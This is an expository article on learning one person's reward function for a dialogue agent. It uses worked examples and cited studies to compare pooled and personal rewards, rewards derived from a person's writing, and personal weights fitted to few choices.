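# Learning one person's reward function for a dialogue agent, and testing whether the agent follows it

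## Personal rewards, shared rewards and what it means to recover one

A dialogue agent is a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that developers have trained to reply to a person over one or more turns. Developers usually train it partly by showing people pairs of replies, asking which they prefer, fitting a scoring rule to the answers, and training the agent to score well. The answers are pooled from many people, so the agent learns to satisfy something like an average taste. Research on personal rewards aims to estimate what one person wants from a reply, based on that person's writing, conversations and choices, and to train or steer an agent accordingly. Whether such an agent follows that person or has only become better for everyone is a separate question, and asking it precisely requires some definitions.

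### From a language model to an agent with a target

Given the words so far, a language model returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so the model assigns a probability to every possible reply y to the conversation so far, x. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy, written here as π(y | x). Many methods treat each reply as a one-off decision, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. These methods leave out the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

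A reward function r(x, y) gives each reply in its context a number, higher for replies the person wants more. We can't observe this function directly. In an early OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, so the researchers asked them to choose the best of several texts instead. A reward model is trained on such data to estimate the reward function. It is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a small layer that returns a single number.

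The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers with choices. It turns the difference in reward between two replies into the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula.

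Training the agent against the reward comes next. Simply maximising the reward would be risky, since the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy can drift towards odd replies that the estimate happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

maximise  (average reward of the replies) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over replies from the new policy, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was still valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only the style of a text, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

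This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise the objective. This requires r − β log(π / π_ref) to be the same for every reply, and rearranging gives the formula above. Each reply's new probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and grows faster when β is small. Training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which policy is optimal for a given reward.

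### A worked example with two replies

Suppose a prompt has two replies, one short and one long, equally good otherwise. Seventy per cent of people prefer the short one, and each of them picks it nine times in ten. The other thirty per cent prefer the long one and are just as consistent. A person in the majority has a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in favour of the short reply, and a person in the minority has the same gap in favour of the long one. These are gaps in personal reward, which is written r_u for a person u.

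When everyone's choices are pooled, the short reply wins with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The shared reward, which is the single reward function that fits this figure, has a gap of ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66 (the match with the probability is a coincidence). Nobody in the population has that gap, and the average of the personal gaps is 0.88. Pooling averages individuals' choice probabilities (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*), and the average probability does not correspond to the average reward. A population of identical people who each picked the short reply 66% of the time would produce the same pooled record, so the shared reward cannot distinguish disagreement from near-indifference.

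Let the starting model send each reply half the time, and apply the formula for the best policy:

| Reward used in training | Share of long replies, β = 1 | Share of long replies, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 50% |
| Shared reward | 34% | 21% |
| Reward of a majority member | 10% | 1.2% |
| Reward of a minority member | 90% | 98.8% |

We can score these agents by a minority member's reward, with the short reply set at 0 and the long one at 2.20. The untrained starting model averages 1.10. At β = 1, the agent trained on that person's own reward averages 1.98, while the agent trained on the shared reward averages 0.75, which is worse for this person than no training. Loosening the penalty to β = 0.1 lowers the shared-reward agent's score further, because it then gives the long reply only about once in 760 times.

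The example is designed to make the conflict obvious. Real replies differ in many ways at once, and people largely agree about most of these differences, such as preferring a correct answer to a wrong one. But even early work found that people disagree a good deal about some texts. When Ziegler and colleagues had their own team pick the best of four texts, its members agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of summaries. These figures mix differences in taste with inconsistency, and a personal reward can capture only the differences in taste.

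### What a pooled reward adds up

When there are only two replies, the shared reward ranks the majority's choice higher. With more replies, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that it beats the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a Bradley–Terry fit to data with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The hidden context that matters here is the identity of the person choosing. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can represent any reward function, with a small penalty on large rewards so that a unique answer exists. Real training data meet these conditions only roughly.

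A shared reward that ranks replies by their average probability of winning can overturn a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C in that order, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses without error. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.6. B beats A with probability 0.4 and C with certainty, for an average of 0.7, so the shared reward ranks B first even though 60% of people prefer A. If C, which is nobody's favourite, were removed from the data, A would rank first. The shared ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other replies the developers include.

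The count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to the other 80%, it is worth 1.2 on average. Including it gives a higher average reward, but the pooled reward ranks it lower because most choices go against it. They note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also prove that the pooled order matches the order of average reward if the hidden differences spread people's rewards in the same way, and independently, for every reply. But when the context stays hidden, no method can guarantee finding the order of average reward from comparisons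 alone, even with unlimited data.

Their experiment on real preference data shows the effect of pooling. Raters judged helpfulness in one half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and harmlessness in the other. The experiment tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which aim to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, one fitted to the harmlessness half on 3.7%, and one fitted to both on 25.1%. The combined model matched neither group, much as the shared reward in the example matches nobody, although the hidden difference here is in the raters' instructions rather than in the raters themselves.

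Sometimes no single reward function fits the pooled choices. For example, three equal groups might rank three replies in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In the pool, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Under any reward function, the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must sum to zero, but fitting the pooled choices would require each gap to be ln 2, for a total of 2.08. Dong and colleagues use the same proportions to show this contradiction. An ordinary reward function does fit each group perfectly on its own.

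A more capable reward model may not fix this. Dong and colleagues split the error of a pooled reward into two parts. The first arises when the model treats distinct replies as the same, and the second when no single number per reply can match the pooled choices. A finer representation shrinks the first part but tends to enlarge the second, because it reveals more of the conflicts. In their tests on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate size. Only one of those datasets, MT-Bench, concerns chatbot replies, so it is still uncertain how much the effect matters in practice for dialogue agents.

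All of this supports personal rewards only with qualifications, because one person's choices are also pooled across moods, tasks and days of the week, and the Borda result applies to them too. Liu and colleagues present the underlying choice to statisticians as a question of what to estimate, and the data do not settle whether that should be an average reward, a subgroup's, a person's or some robust compromise.

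### What a person's choices leave open

A reward model that receives only one person's choices cannot recover some features of r_u, however many choices it receives.

Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy also stays the same, because Z(x) absorbs the constant. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for training an agent, but it matters when comparing people. If a reply scores 3 under Ana's reward model and 5 under Ben's, we can't tell from the scores which of them likes it more. Before averaging raw scores across people, an evaluation needs to set a common zero, such as the score of the starting model's reply to the same prompt.

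Strength of preference is harder to determine. If Ana picks the long reply 90% of the time, she may have a gap of 2.20 and an ordinary amount of noise in her choices, or a gap of 4.40 and twice the noise. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a reliability number for each annotator. This works when all annotators share one reward, because comparing their choices then shows which ones are less reliable. If each person also has their own reward, their choices determine only the product of reliability and reward gap. That product is enough to rank the replies but not to find the best policy, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. In the table above, doubling the gap raises the share of long replies sent to a minority member from 90% to 98.8%.

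Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out in general what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward. They found that noisy choices can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. An analyst who knows the form of the noise can use how often a person wavers between two options to infer the gap in reward between them. If the person never wavers, the analyst learns only which option they prefer. This problem arises early in practice. If someone picks the short reply ten times out of ten, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so the estimated gap depends on whatever limit the engineers put on large rewards.

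Other signals might supply the missing preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) uses response times and agreement between annotators as proxies, but warns that both are often noisy and confounded. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) claims that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, cannot adapt correctly to a new person's reward from binary choices alone, however many are in its prompt. It also claims that adding response times fixes this. The theorem covers a single layer with a simplified form of attention and most of its weights fixed. In the same set-up, logistic regression on unlimited, sufficiently varied choices would find the person's reward, so the failure comes from that small model rather than from the choices.

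Everything so far assumes that people tend to choose what has the higher reward for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by two unknowns: a reward function, and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows the behaviour perfectly, every reward function is compatible with it, because some planner always connects the two. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour.

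The paper's main contribution is to show that the usual solution, preferring the simplest explanation, fails. A sensible account of Ana is that she wants long replies and mostly chooses what she wants. The reverse account, that she wants short replies and mostly chooses what she does not want, predicts the same behaviour and is hardly longer to describe. The account on which she wants nothing and merely produces choices is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of behaviour can supply. They argue only qualitatively that the sensible account is more complex than the one on which she wants nothing, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of a reasonable programming language. They also point out that people judge one another's wants all the time and often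 agree, so workable assumptions must exist.

The Bradley–Terry model is such an assumption. Nobody seriously believes that Ana reliably picks what she dislikes, but she may pick long replies because length looks like expertise, or click one even though she has no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions of the standard method: that each person has a preference about the reply, that the question captures it, and that pooling people's answers recovers the truth when they disagree. Work on personal rewards drops the third assumption but depends more on the first two, because quirks unrelated to what people want can partly cancel across thousands of annotators but remain in a reward fitted to one person.

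### Three meanings of recovery

Whether these gaps in knowledge matter depends on what the reward function will be used for. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them gives the same result for that purpose. Saying that a method has "recovered" somebody's reward is therefore incomplete without a stated purpose. Claims about personal rewards tend to conflate three things.

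One purpose of recovering a reward function is to predict the person's new choices. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of the person's choices not used in training for which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply they picked. Guessing scores 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports this accuracy as its main result. The puzzle about planners hardly matters for this purpose, since a wrong account of why Ana chooses long replies may still predict that she will.

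Recovering a person's reward can also mean distinguishing it from other people's, which is measured with two gaps. The own-versus-shared gap is the score with the person's own reward or history minus the score with a shared reward or no history. The own-versus-other gap instead subtracts the score with someone else's reward or history.

In the remaining sense, recovering a person's reward means that the agent's replies score higher under that person's true reward than those of any other agent with the same amount of drift.

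An invented example shows that a reward model can predict a person's choices well without learning what distinguishes that person from others. Ana and Ben each choose between replies in the same 100 test pairs. In 80 pairs, only one reply is correct, and both people pick it. In the other 20, both replies are correct, but one has 50 words and the other 200. Ana always picks the long one and Ben the short one. Suppose Ana's reward model has learned only to prefer correct replies, so it picks at random in these 20 pairs. It predicts about 90 of her 100 choices. A model fitted to Ben that has learned the same thing also predicts about 90 of hers. Held-out accuracy is therefore about 90%, while the own-versus-other gap is about zero.

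Suppose both models improve until they get length right too. Ana's model now predicts all 100 of her choices and Ben's model predicts 80 of them, a gap of 20 points, so her reward is clearly distinct from his. Ana likes replies up to about 250 words and loses patience after that, but no reply in the data was longer than 200 words, so "longer is better" fits every choice she made. If an agent is trained on her model with only a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, it moves towards replies of 2,000 words. Her model scores these replies highest, but she would prefer Ben's agent. A stronger penalty would help, provided the starting model seldom writes 2,000 words.

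A high score under a person's own reward is no evidence that the agent has followed that person. For a majority member of the 70/30 population with β = 0.1, the agent trained on the shared reward sends the short reply 99.9% of the time. This is almost the best result that person could get, yet the agent has used no information specific to them. Testing whether an agent follows someone requires comparing its score with that of an agent trained on the shared reward or on another person's reward.

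Checking the agent's replies in this way requires the person's true reward, which nobody has. Experimenters can instead ask the person to judge the replies, or they can write a reward function for a simulated person, use it to generate choices, and test whether training recovers it. Ziegler and colleagues did an early version of the simulated test, though with a general target rather than a personal one. They took a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews as the true reward, simulated a labeller who always chose the text with the higher score, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 choices were enough to train a small model nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier. No real person will make that many choices. In PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on replies from many language models, participants have 5.7 conversations each on average, according to Lee and colleagues.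 Today's reward models start from far better language models and need fewer choices, but most personal methods still use other people's data, for instance by writing r_u as a personal mix of a few shared scoring rules. Using that data can improve predictions for everyone at once, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a reward is personal.

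## Language models built from one person's writing

Few people will compare enough pairs of replies to fit their own reward model, but many have years of emails, posts or reviews. Developers can use this writing to build a personal language model, which predicts what one person would write, and then turn its predictions into a reward. This works only if people want an agent to write the way they do.

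### Four ways to adapt a model to one writer

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and puts some of the person's past texts into its prompt. LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues published in 2024, made this a standard test. In its news task, the model has to write the headline a particular author gave an article, and it can draw on that author's earlier articles and headlines. A search program picks the ones that share the most distinctive words with the new article. The system stores the person's texts and needs no training, but each prompt is longer and includes only a small part of the person's history. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) follows the benchmark's practice of retrieving three past items, although the median author in its news data has 143.

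Choosing example texts by topic may also be a poor way to convey style. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had language models imitate emails from the energy company Enron. When the models were given five randomly chosen emails by the sender, a program trained to recognise the senders included the right person in its top five guesses for 69% of the imitations. The figure was 36% when the five emails were on the same topic as the email being imitated. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of examples leaves out much of how a person writes.

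OPPU, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a small set of weights for each person on their past tasks and the text they wrote for each task. A common way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and learns a correction to some of its weight matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. LoRA writes the correction as the product of two thin matrices, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. The system must train and store a separate set of corrections for each person, and may have to retrain them as the person's writing changes. A short history provides little data to generalise from, and training on the new texts can erase skills the model already had.

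*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval and OPPU on five writing tasks, testing on the 100 users with the longest histories. It used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the generated text and the person's real text share in the same order, even if other words come between them. OPPU starts from a model that has already learned the task from other people's data, so this shared model is a natural baseline.

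| ROUGE-L | News headline | Scholarly title | Abstract | Review | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.105 | 0.324 | 0.186 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| General model with retrieved history | 0.124 | 0.347 | 0.205 | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| Shared model, trained on other people | 0.179 | 0.456 | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| OPPU, then trained on the person | 0.182 | 0.454 | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.112 |

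On headlines, OPPU beats the general model by 0.077, but 0.074 of that gain comes from other people's data. The user's own data adds the remaining 0.003. It slightly lowers the score on titles and adds more on abstracts (0.014) and reviews (0.012), perhaps because writers can differ more from one another in longer texts. Most people have shorter histories than these 100 users, so their own data may well add less.

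A system can also represent a person's history as a list of numbers. In the simplest version described in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each number is between −1 and 1 and records the person's attitude to one quality of a reply. If Ana has 0.8 for brevity and −0.5 for humour, a reply that rates 0.9 on brevity and 0.4 on humour scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. Most systems keep these numbers fixed, although the same person may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and a warm one elsewhere. Ma and colleagues instead run the person's retrieved texts, or a summary of them, through a language model and keep its internal state at the last token, a vector of 3,584 numbers that aren't tied to named qualities. The vector takes up about 7 kilobytes at two bytes per number and needs no training for the individual, but it may record what the texts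 are about and lose what distinguishes their author.

*Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model, called a preference agent, to describe a person's writing habits as rules. First, a large model drafts each of the person's past texts from a bullet-point summary. It then compares its draft with the real text and writes rules that would make the draft more like the real text, such as "no greeting, two sentences at most". The small model, Llama-3-8B, learns to predict these rules from the summary. When the person wants a new email, the small model writes the rules and the large one follows them. The system stores a LoRA-style set of corrections to the small model for each person. Training fits in 16 GB of graphics memory, which a good home computer can have, and the rules add 100 to 150 tokens to each request.

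Shashidhar and colleagues asked GPT-4o and human judges which output was closer to the real text. GPT-4o chose the rule-guided text over text from the large model with a few examples in its prompt 62% of the time, and the humans chose it 73% of the time. Against text from a small model trained directly on the texts, GPT-4o chose it 84% of the time and the humans 92%. The human judges complained that the directly trained model invented important facts. One of the three datasets consists of articles from *The New Yorker* by 401 writers, so from that dataset the agent learned a magazine's house style rather than one person's.

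In an early own-versus-other test, they also trained one agent on each of five Enron senders and had each agent write for all five. Agents generally did best for their own sender. The measure compares the meaning of texts, so the senders' recurring subjects could have contributed to this result as well as their style. The rules can also transfer poorly between models. Rules written by GPT-4 guided Llama models less well than Llama's own rules. Rules written by human experts performed 16.8% worse than those written by a model.

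### From likelihood to reward

The previous section gave the best policy for a reward r: multiply the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescale. Read backwards, the same formula gives a reward for a personal model. If π₀ is the general model and π_u the personal one, then

r_u(x, y) = β · log[π_u(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

A reply gets a high reward when the personal model gives it a much higher probability than the general model does. For example, a colleague asks Ana whether she can meet on Thursday. The probabilities below are invented, and β = 1.

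| Possible answer | General model | Ana's model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK." | 0.050 | 0.030 | −0.51 |
| "Thursday works, see you at 10." | 0.002 | 0.012 | 1.79 |
| "Thank you for reaching out! I would be delighted to meet." | 0.020 | 0.004 | −1.61 |

Ana's model gives "OK." the highest probability, but so does the general model, so the answer isn't distinctive of her. Dividing each answer's probability under Ana's model by its probability under the general model ranks "Thursday works" first. It scores 3.40 higher than the effusive answer, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Ana would prefer it 97% of the time. We can't determine β from Ana's writing, so we don't know how strong her preferences are, and her choices don't tell us either.

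If an agent trained on this reward starts from the general model, and the penalty for drifting from that model is the same β, the best policy is Ana's model itself. Halving the penalty squares the ratio, so the agent exaggerates whatever distinguishes Ana from an average writer. Among these three answers, "Thursday works" has a 3% share under the general model, 26% under Ana's model and 79% under the agent with the halved penalty.

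The personal model can share a general model's weights and differ only in its prompt. *EXACT* (2026) applies the formula this way, so the reward compares a reply's probability with and without the prompt change. *Drift* (2025) uses a weighted sum of several such probability ratios to steer a model's choice of words as it writes.

Bu and colleagues apply the ratio token by token in CoPe, a form of reward-guided decoding. At each step, CoPe keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the personal model's top choice, then picks the one with the highest log π_u − α log π₀. An α of 1 gives the full ratio, and 0 gives ordinary decoding from the personal model. Bu and colleagues used 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones, so CoPe stays fairly close to ordinary decoding. They trained the personal model without a drift penalty, but argue that the ratio is still a valid reward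 because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. Freezing the weights is only roughly analogous to a drift penalty, since a small correction added to them can still change a model's output a lot.

The choice of π₀ affects how personal the reward is. CoPe did worst when π₀ was the original model and better when it was the shared model trained on other people. The algebra suggests why:

log(π_u / π_original) = log(π_u / π_shared) + log(π_shared / π_original)

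The last term is the same function for everyone. It measures how well a reply fits the task, and dividing by the shared model removes it.

A person's writing can also supply preference comparisons. DITTO, a method from 2024, treats a person's own text as preferred to the model's attempts at the same task. Similarly, before decoding, Bu and colleagues sample three attempts from the shared model, treat the one with the lowest ratio as the rejected text, and train the personal model to assign a higher implied reward to the person's real text. This training and the decoding rule together raised ROUGE-L from 0.218 to 0.239 on abstracts but only from 0.182 to 0.184 on headlines. Averaged over the five tasks, CoPe scored 5.7% above OPPU and 10.6% above the shared model.

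These pairs could inflate such gains because human writing always wins over machine writing, and the two are easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, on real texts and on imitations. It classed at least 99% of the real texts as human, but at most 55% of the imitations, and often under 20%. A model can therefore win many of these comparisons by sounding less like a machine, which would raise its score for every user. Using other people's texts as the losers would prevent this, but Bu and colleagues avoided them for practical and privacy reasons. Their main results also don't include a run with another person's weights, which would show how much of the gain is personal.

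### Judges that recognise an author

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one judge for everyone instead of a model for each person. The judge reads a sample of someone's writing and two candidate texts, reasons in words about the style, and scores each candidate on how close it is to the sample. In the training pairs, the better text is either another piece by the same author or a real text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text is either by a different author or generated by a language model, and the generated texts are either off topic or attempts to imitate the style.

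Li and colleagues built about 17,200 of these pairs from the work of 63 authors. They had a large model write out its reasoning for each pair, discarded the reasoning that led to the wrong choice, and trained a model with 7 billion weights on the rest. They then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, giving it a score of 1 for ranking a pair correctly, 0 for ranking it wrongly and −1 for output in the wrong format.

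The judge picked the right text in 93.8% of pairs from a collection of news articles and 94.6% of pairs from a collection that included emails and essays, when tested on writers not in its training data. Before training, it scored 77.6% and 75.8%. The trained judge reached 92.3% on genres it wasn't trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. Llama-3.1-70B, a general model ten times the size, did about as well without training for this task, scoring 94.3% on both main collections and 93.7% on the new genres.

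The main test has 334 pairs from only five authors. Even if the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so the differences between the two best models are weak evidence that either is better. If the test pairs have the same mix as the training pairs, a model could also get some of them right by spotting machine text or an irrelevant topic, without knowing anything about the author. The correct answer in every pair depends on who wrote a text, not on which text the author would rather read.

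Ma and colleagues use a far smaller model to reward closeness to a person's writing. A language model writes 64 candidates for each task, and each candidate's label is its ROUGE-L score against the text the person wrote. A network with 2.8 million weights learns to predict this label from three vectors, which represent the task, the person's history and the candidate. The language model that wrote the candidates also produces the vectors, so the network only has to do the scoring. Ma and colleagues call this separation of reading from scoring "factorized".

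They tested the ranker with best-of-N sampling, generating 64 candidates and returning the one with the highest score. On all nine datasets, it beat the best of four general reward models, each with seven or eight billion weights, by 0.010 to 0.048 ROUGE-L. When one of those large models was trained on the same kind of labels, it beat a larger version of the ranker by 0.004 to 0.026.

Ma and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models already write well-personalised candidates and only fail to select them. They base this on the finding that choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L keeps improving the score as the pool grows, while choosing with the best general reward model achieves at most 23% of that improvement. But some of the improvement may come from chance matches in wording, because the highest of 64 scores is partly due to chance. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L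 also has the highest BLEU, another measure of word overlap, in only 12% to 37% of pools.

They also compared the ranker with methods that use a person's labelled choices. Four of these, VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, represent each person by a few numbers. GPO takes the person's labelled examples as input, and SynthesizeMe uses them to write a persona summary that guides a language model's judgments. The task was to explain why a product or place suits a user, and the target was the user's own review-style explanation.

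| ROUGE-L, best of 64 | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.2690 | 0.1957 | 0.1743 |
| Factorised ranker | 0.2641 | 0.1906 | 0.1685 |
| VPL | 0.2628 | 0.1916 | 0.1697 |
| PAL | 0.2596 | 0.1902 | 0.1614 |
| PReF | 0.2598 | 0.1791 | 0.1526 |
| LoRe | 0.2503 | 0.1798 | 0.1544 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.1962 | 0.1687 | 0.1381 |

No person chose between texts in this experiment, so the table isn't evidence that writing can replace choices. In each labelled pair, the "chosen" text is the one with the higher ROUGE-L score against the user's own text. All the methods therefore learn from the user's writing, in different forms, although several were designed to learn from people's choices.

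The ranker also seems to use little information about the individual. When Ma and colleagues replaced each user's fitted numbers or examples with another user's, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. The ranker's lead over the best general reward model on Amazon was 60 times as large. Ma and colleagues reason that the ranker had little to add because the language model had the user's profile in its prompt, so the candidates were already personal. The ranker may also have learned what distinguishes users' reviews in general from an assistant's prose. Under either explanation, the reward it learned in this test is close to one shared by all users.

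### How well models imitate ordinary people

All these rewards depend on a model's ability to capture how a particular person writes. Wang and colleagues measured this for 400 ordinary authors. GPT-4.1 summarised a real text by each author, and another model wrote a new version from the summary, using either five other texts by the same author or none. A trained classifier then judged whether the new version and the original had the same author. The table covers the four models they tested both with and without the other texts.

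| Share judged to have the same author | Five examples | No examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% | 2–4 points |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% | about 11 points |
| Forum posts | 56–66% | 49–57% | 6–13 points |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% | 7–11 points |

News has almost the highest scores and the smallest gain from the author's own texts. Models given only the summary reached 93%, probably because journalists cover different subjects and the classifier uses subject matter as well as style. Without the no-examples column, the news result would look like near-perfect imitation. Raising the number of examples from two to ten made little difference in any genre. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not train models on each author's texts.

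Survey answers test whether a model captures a person's opinions. For Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset, 2,058 people each answered 500 questions over three waves. A language model acting as a person's "digital twin" reads their earlier answers and predicts their responses to 88 questions kept back for testing. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), a University of Chicago study using this dataset, describes mixed evidence on how much detail a twin needs. It cites 2024 work by Park and colleagues in which summarising people's interview transcripts hardly reduced accuracy, but on Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues found that a persona summary did worse than the full record of answers. The study therefore tests whether organisation matters by sorting each person's answers into background, ways of deciding, and preferences.

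As with headlines, a twin's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the accuracy of a program that predicts the most common answer for everyone.

### Writing like someone and writing for them

Better imitation alone would not make the likelihood ratio measure what Ana wants. The formula is an identity that holds for any two models that give every reply some probability, so any model is the best policy for the reward computed from it. A model trained on the speeches of a politician Ana detests would yield a reward that is just as valid mathematically. Connecting the reward to Ana's wishes requires assuming that she writes what she would like to read. This is an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply such assumptions.

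The assumption is reasonable when the agent drafts an email in Ana's name, and LaMP's headline and title generation tasks are of this kind. It is much weaker when the agent answers her. Someone who types hurried, misspelt questions may want careful and complete answers. A student's essays contain mistakes that she does not want in the agent's explanations. A person's opinions show which claims they would agree with, but rewarding text that is probable under a model of their writing also rewards the agent for repeating their errors.

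Guan and colleagues say that posts, chats and reviews only "vaguely" reflect how users judge particular replies. In one of their examples, a user asks for an explanation of quantum computing, then complains that the answer is too theoretical and asks for real-world examples. The content of the complaint is good evidence that the user wants practical answers, but its manner is blunt and impatient, and a judge of authorship would rate a blunt and impatient reply highly. A persona summary or a set of rules can keep the content and ignore the manner, but only if the system that writes it distinguishes the two.

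Confusing the two can make an agent much worse. Suppose the minority member in the previous section's worked example, who prefers the long reply by 2.20, writes briefly herself, so that the likelihood ratio favours the short reply by 3.40. With β = 1, an agent trained on the ratio would do very well on a test of whether it writes like her, but it would send her the long reply only 3% of the time. Its average score under her true reward would be 0.07, compared with 0.75 for the agent trained on the shared reward and 1.10 for an agent with no training.

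None of the main evaluations of CoPe, PersRM-R1, preference agents or the factorised ranker would detect this failure, because they score resemblance to a reference text. Ma and colleagues' three question-answering datasets come closest to an agent's real task, since the target is a reference answer to the person's question, but the score still measures word overlap with that answer rather than the person's own choice between replies.

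## Fitting a reward model to one person's choices

A person's choices between replies show what they want to read more directly than their writing does, but there are far fewer choices to learn from. In the studies below, a new person usually supplies about ten comparisons or fewer, and at most fifty. Even a small reward model can have thousands of weights to fit. One common design freezes a language model and learns one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in its internal summary of a reply. Some setting of those weights will reproduce almost any ten choices exactly, even if the person flipped a coin each time, and two settings that reproduce all ten may predict different eleventh choices. Ten choices, each between two replies, have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so on their own they can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of people.

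Developers therefore train most of the reward model on other people's choices and fit only a small part to the individual's. The design of that part determines whose preferences the model can represent.

### Personal weights on shared scores

LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that people judge replies by the same few qualities but differ in how much each quality matters to them. A set of K base functions φ₁ to φ_K scores every reply, and each person has one weight per function:

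r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

Lee and colleagues describe this approach with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For example, if the two base functions are brevity and warmth, Clara's weights might be (0.8, 0.2) and David's (0.2, 0.8).

| | Brevity | Warmth | Clara's reward | David's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Reply B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

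Clara's reward for A is 0.48 higher than her reward for B, so under the Bradley–Terry model she chooses A with probability 0.62. David's gap is the same size but favours B, so he chooses A with probability 0.38.

Engineers fit the base functions and the training people's weights jointly to the recorded choices. They don't specify the qualities in advance, so a learned base function may not match any quality that has a name. For a new person, they keep the base functions fixed and fit only the K weights. If Clara faces ten pairs like this one and picks the A-type reply six times, the best-fitting weights are about (0.75, 0.25).

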